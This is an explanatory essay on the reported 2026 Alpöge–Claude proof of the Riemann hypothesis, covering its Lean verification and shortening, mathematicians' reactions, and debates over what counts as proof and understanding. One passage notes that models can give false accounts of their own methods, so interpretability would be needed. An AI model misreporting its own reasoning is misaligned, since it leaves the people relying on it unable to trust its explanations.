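$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\cdots=\prod_{p\ \text{prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}$$

The sum equals the product over primes because every whole number above 1 factorises into primes in exactly one way. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers *s* = *a* + *bi*, including those for which the sum doesn't settle on a value, and asked where it equals zero. As *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains, it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that *a* is ½ at all those other points, which would put them on a single line. An online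 database contains more than 103 billion of them, all on the line, but no list can rule out an exception among the rest.

A zero with real part *a* adds an error to the estimated number of primes up to *x*, and that error grows roughly as *x<sup>a</sup>*. When *x* is a million, this is 1,000 if *a* is ½, as the Riemann hypothesis requires, and about 31,600 for an exception with *a* equal to 0.75. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved in October, is only the claim that *a* stays below some fixed number less than 1.

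### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, posted a four-page note on his website. He wrote that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version that covers a family of similar functions. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), he had worked with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November.

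The proof builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the task is to limit how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. In outline, his method goes like this:

1. Build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and arrange for each of these zeros to count *m* times.
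2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats.
3. So there are at most *D*/*m* solutions.

For example, (*x* − 3)² has a zero at 3 that counts twice, because its slope is zero there too. Making zeros count several times therefore depends on calculus, but whole numbers have no slopes. Alpöge and Claude instead used a chain of *theta lifts*, which transform one highly symmetric function into another.

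thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had seen two quite different ideas work together in a toy version of the problem, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation for the real one. After that, he writes, Claude began to leave him in awe. He describes only one of Claude's contributions in detail, the length of the chain. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested √*X* lifts, or a thousand if *X* is a million. He says there were tens of moments like this.

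He also admits he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). The later part of the argument relies on these symmetric functions. His summary of Claude's parts came from a machine-written draft, and he warned in a footnote that it "might make zero sense".

Nearly everything known about this division of labour comes from Alpöge. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he made his announcement the week of its stock market debut. But he also gave away much of the credit for the best-known result in mathematics, which people rarely do without a reason.

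### Checking the proof and shortening it

The proof's correctness doesn't depend on anyone's account of how it was found. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib organisations certified it the next day. Mint (2026) reports that they ran several checkers on an inert copy, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere. Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

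The number theorist Michael Rubinstein also checked all 175,187 files on his university's computers. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had slipped in an extra assumption. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale* that experts think everything has held up, though one physics student has kept insisting that the proof fails.

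On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version with about 76,000 lines and another with about 300,000 that is meant to be easier to read. The short version proves exactly the same theorems, and six checkers accepted it after five hours. Reading the original at five seconds a line for eight hours a day would take eight years, and reading the short version would take about two weeks. Even then, a person could read every line and still not understand the idea.

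Alpöge had written that a version in English came to more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said this was a joke and apologised, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. He added that the code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". News reports were still repeating the page count as fact in December. Because Sernau's team removed more than 99% of the lines in five days, the size of the original is a poor measure of how hard the argument is.

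There are now partial accounts for human readers. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. MeteoWeb reports that on 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, went further with a six-page note, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, that sets out the logical core. Six pages may be enough to convey a strategy, but other experts will find out whether they can reconstruct the missing parts from the note only by trying.

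The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis but hasn't decided whether to award it for an AI's proof. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it couldn't have paid out yet even if people had written the proof without AI.

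### Who understands the proof

On most accounts, understanding why something is true involves being able to do more with an explanation than repeat it. A function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found in 1936 provides a good test of this ability. It has the same kind of symmetry as zeta but infinitely many zeros off the line, so any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to use something that zeta has and this function lacks, such as the product over primes. Someone who understands why zeta's zeros lie on the line should therefore be able to say where the proof would fail for this function.

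Lean's checker can't do this. If someone adapted the code to Davenport and Heilbronn's function, Lean would reject it and report the line that failed, but it would do the same for a typing mistake. Lean can follow every step, the first ability on Alison Hills's list, only in the sense that it confirms each step is allowed.

The case for Claude is much stronger. It suggested the right length for the chain, so it seems to know what the chain is for. The method also extends to the generalised hypothesis, and Hills's account relies most on the ability to handle similar cases. Claude also helped to shorten the proof. That would be further evidence on Wilkenfeld's account of understanding as compression, but much of the shortening may have come from deleting material that the argument never used.

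Other evidence about Claude is missing. Alpöge's sessions with the model would show which ideas came from whom and how many of Claude's suggestions failed. If only one in a thousand was any good, the choice of √*X* would look more like search than insight. Researchers could also ask a fresh copy of the model about Davenport and Heilbronn's function, and about other altered versions of the problem, without letting it read what people have since written about the proof. A good explanation wouldn't be conclusive, since models can give false accounts of their own methods. Researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether its stated reason for choosing √*X* played any part in the choice.

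Alpöge chose the approach and understands the toy version, so he can presumably explain why something like Stepanov's method might work for whole numbers. But he says he could not have answered detailed questions about the later steps when he announced the proof.

Number theorists other than Alpöge had less information. Most of them already believed the hypothesis, so Lean's check confirmed what they expected. They wanted to know why it is true. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard of the University of Oxford was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and noted that no human fully understands it yet. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* relates that he told a reporter he was 98 or 99 percent certain the result was correct even before Lean's developers had certified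 the code.

Others were harsher. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that scientists ask "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Brian Conrad of Stanford called releasing a proof without fully understanding it "frankly completely outrageous".

Conrad had a particular reason to be upset, because he had spent months helping his former student Alessandro Masullo with a proof that Masullo had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. After Alpöge's announcement, they released the unfinished 940-page draft. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, people used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours, and page 522 still contains a reminder to state and prove the main theorems. Masullo can explain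 what each part of his argument is meant to do, but nobody knows whether the argument works.

### Whether it counts as a proof

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that mathematicians are right to be dissatisfied. As De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, see it, a proof has to be something that people can share and understand, and it has to give them insight. Part of their argument concerns what makes proof special as a reason for belief. We can set that part out in four steps:

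1. A proof gives a mathematician a reason to believe a theorem that doesn't depend on taking anyone's word for it.
2. It can do this only if she can follow it.
3. Nobody can follow 17 million lines of Lean.
4. So those lines are not a proof in the sense that matters to mathematicians.

Mathematicians constantly rely on results they haven't checked, but any mathematician could in principle check an ordinary proof herself.

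A defender of the Lean proof could answer that she can check it herself too. Rubinstein published his scripts, so anyone with a large enough computer can run the whole test without trusting Alpöge, Claude or Rubinstein. She does have to trust the checking programs, but that is more like trusting a telescope than taking someone's word. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that she would still learn only *that* the theorem is true. This seems right, but it means their case depends more on the need for insight than on the danger of relying on others.

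Mathematicians have also accepted proofs that nobody could read in full. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to check nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. Many people disliked the proof, but textbooks call the result a theorem. Appel and Haken could at least explain why checking those arrangements was enough, whereas in November's proof Claude supplied much of the strategy as well as the details.

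The definition also has the awkward consequence that the same 76,000 lines would become a proof, with no change to the code, if number theorists worked through the short Lean version next year and came to understand it. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that the proof would be the explanation people write next year, and that the code was only a reason to look for one, but the disagreement would then be mostly about the word "proof".

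Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. The history of the four-colour theorem supports the claim that it isn't necessary. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. In one respect, though, the failed proof taught mathematicians more than confirmation that the theorem was true would have. Heawood used Kempe's main idea to prove that five colours suffice, and Appel and Haken built on it too.

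Mathematicians can use a checked proof without understanding it, just as people use medicines without knowing how they work. Many theorems assume that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption from those that need only the version Alpöge and Claude proved.

### What mathematicians wanted from a proof

The American mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics. He wrote that they aren't trying to meet an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs", a passage quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. Bessis' *The fall of the theorem economy* opens with Thurston's later summary that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by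 themselves.

Thurston had learned this from experience. In the early 1970s he proved a series of strong theorems about *foliations*, which divide a space into layers, somewhat like the pages of a book. Within a few years most people had left the subject. Mathematicians told him they were advising students not to go into it because he was leaving little to prove, though he thought plenty of interesting work remained. He partly blamed his own papers, which readers could follow only if they already shared his way of thinking. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he spent far more time explaining his ideas, and many others went on to prove theorems with them.

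So even a person who understands a field very well can drive others out of it. Terence Tao compared what Alpöge and Claude had done to strip-mining, which extracts everything valuable and leaves the land barren. Thurston drove people out when he worked in the first way but not the second, which suggests that the damage depends largely on what happens after the proof, and people can still influence that.

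Mathematicians call the work that follows a difficult proof *digesting* it. They look for the few essential steps, replace long calculations with known theorems, and try the idea on other problems to see where else it works. This can make a proof much shorter. OpenAI's paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis had 49 pages, and within a few weeks Radziwiłł said he could summarise the argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

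Someone who has struggled with a problem for years knows which approaches fail and why. This knowledge, which Tao calls a proof's "penumbra", affects how she writes the proof, down to the order of the steps and the choice of symbols. An AI's proof can pass every check without it, but is then harder to understand, because a reader can't tell whether a strange step is the key idea or an accident of the search.

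A proof is easier to understand when its ideas are familiar, and the Riemann proof may have fewer familiar ideas than the quasi-Riemann proof. Jonathan Keating found much that was familiar in the quasi-Riemann proof, but at first glance he thought the later one was completely different, and he called the result "several orders of magnitude more shocking", the Hindustan Times reports. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects mathematicians can get a readable version under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*. Alpöge thinks most of his code will prove unnecessary. He has always believed the hypothesis should have a simple proof, IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* reports, and he takes the number of difficult steps as a sign that mathematicians haven't yet found the right framework.

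### Whether some explanations are beyond people

All of this assumes that there is something people can understand. In his work on computer simulations, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *opaque* to someone at a given time if she doesn't know all the steps that matter to whether its result is justified. It is *essentially opaque* to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

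Opacity in Humphreys's sense always depends on who is looking and when. The quasi-Riemann proof was opaque to Radziwiłł in early October and much less so a few weeks later. The Riemann proof is also opaque in a different way from Claude, the neural network that helped to find it. Anyone can see which rule justifies any line of the proof's code, but readers can't see how the lines fit together. For the numbers inside Claude, nobody can find even a rule that justifies each one.

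Colin McGinn thinks that people may never be able to understand some theories. In 1989 he called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey can't grasp the concept of an electron, however long we teach it, and McGinn sees no reason to think that human minds are free of such limits. His example was consciousness. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains it, but that we may be unable to form the concept of that property.

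If McGinn is right, an AI system that forms concepts differently from humans might find a true theory that no person could understand. People could still test the theory's predictions, just as monkeys could learn that pressing a switch turns on a light.

David Deutsch takes the opposite view. He holds that people can understand anything a mind can understand, given enough time and memory, because they can write things down, build computers and invent new languages. The monkey can't do any of these things, so on his view it is a poor comparison. But having enough paper isn't the same as understanding, since Searle could have followed his rulebook in the Chinese room forever without learning Chinese. Deutsch therefore needs to show that people can turn any amount of written reasoning into concepts they can use.

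Mathematics provides a firmer result than either argument. Some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. If a program could use the number of symbols in any theorem's statement to calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof, we could find out whether any statement was provable by checking every text up to that limit. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine this for all statements. So for any limit that a program could calculate, some theorem has no proof within it.

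It follows that any fixed set of axioms has theorems whose proofs are all too long to read in a lifetime. A stronger set of axioms can shorten some of those proofs, but it will have other theorems with unreadably long proofs. This does not show that the Riemann hypothesis is such a theorem. Its proof shrank more than 200 times in five days, and Rubinstein could already state the main inequality in classical terms.

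### Learning from what a machine found

Experts have sometimes gained an understanding that a machine's result didn't provide. One example came from an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked Claude for a proof, and the model tried more than 600 approaches without success, according to Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis*. It then turned to a more modest goal and found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function.

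Anthropic says Sumner's contribution was mostly encouragement. Claude had other copies of itself look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch, and it downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new. It also recommended that a human number theorist look at the work. At the time, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved.

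Youness Lamzouri, an expert at the University of Lorraine in France, later confirmed Claude's progress by a different, more intuitive method, then obtained new results about how the primes are distributed. He compares Claude to big machines that dig a treasure out of an archaeological site, while people dig carefully because they want to know how it got there.

Lamzouri considers his route more intuitive, but his new results are better evidence that he understood something. They also show a practical benefit of understanding a proof. However, he knew before he started that a proof was possible, which is a considerable hint, and he was already an expert on the subject.

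Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this sort of learning more directly in a study published in 2025. They wanted to teach chess grandmasters some of AlphaZero's ideas:

1. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that distinguished the line of play it preferred from the lines it rejected.
2. They kept the patterns that an earlier version of the network could learn from a set of examples.
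3. They also required the patterns to be more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.
4. They picked chess positions that illustrated each remaining pattern.

Four grandmasters chose moves in some of these positions, studied the moves AlphaZero would have made, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four scored higher on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

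The study had four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded patterns that another network couldn't learn from examples, so the result doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. And a grandmaster can learn to choose the right move without being able to say why it is right. Still, the players were among the best in the world, and they had something to learn from a machine. They learned it without any explanation in words, whereas the ophthalmologists who learned to recognise male and female retinas had a list of signs to look for.

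### What human understanding is worth

Lamzouri and the grandmasters spent time on something a machine could already do. Heidari and Mohseni argued in 2026 that human understanding is itself an aim of science. If they are right, a science that produced only correct answers would be incomplete, even if those answers let people predict and build everything they wanted to.

The obvious objection is that understanding these results would take experts away from other work. If two experts needed three months to understand each of the roughly 700 results that OpenAI released in October, the whole set would take 350 person-years. In medicine, patients could die while waiting for an explanation. Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than seventy years before John Vane and his colleagues worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation, and few people think those doctors should have waited.

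One reason to seek understanding is that it often leads to new uses. Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making substances called prostaglandins. This line of research soon explained how aspirin keeps blood from clotting, which helped doctors work out that a small daily dose can prevent heart attacks in people who have already had one. Someone who knew only that aspirin relieves headaches would have had no reason to try it against heart attacks.

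That answer will weaken as AI improves. A system that could work out aspirin's mechanism could also find the drug's other uses, and people would get the benefits without understanding either. Human understanding would then matter only for its own sake, or because people who can't follow a system's reasoning can't tell when it is solving a different problem from the one they intended.

Even then, people who value understanding could study only the few of the 700 results that matter most to them, as mathematicians already do with each other's papers. The Riemann hypothesis would rank near the top for almost all of them. Understanding the results may also become easier, since the systems that produce unreadable proofs can help make them readable. Rubinstein posted the first 164 pages of his guide the day after Alpöge's announcement.
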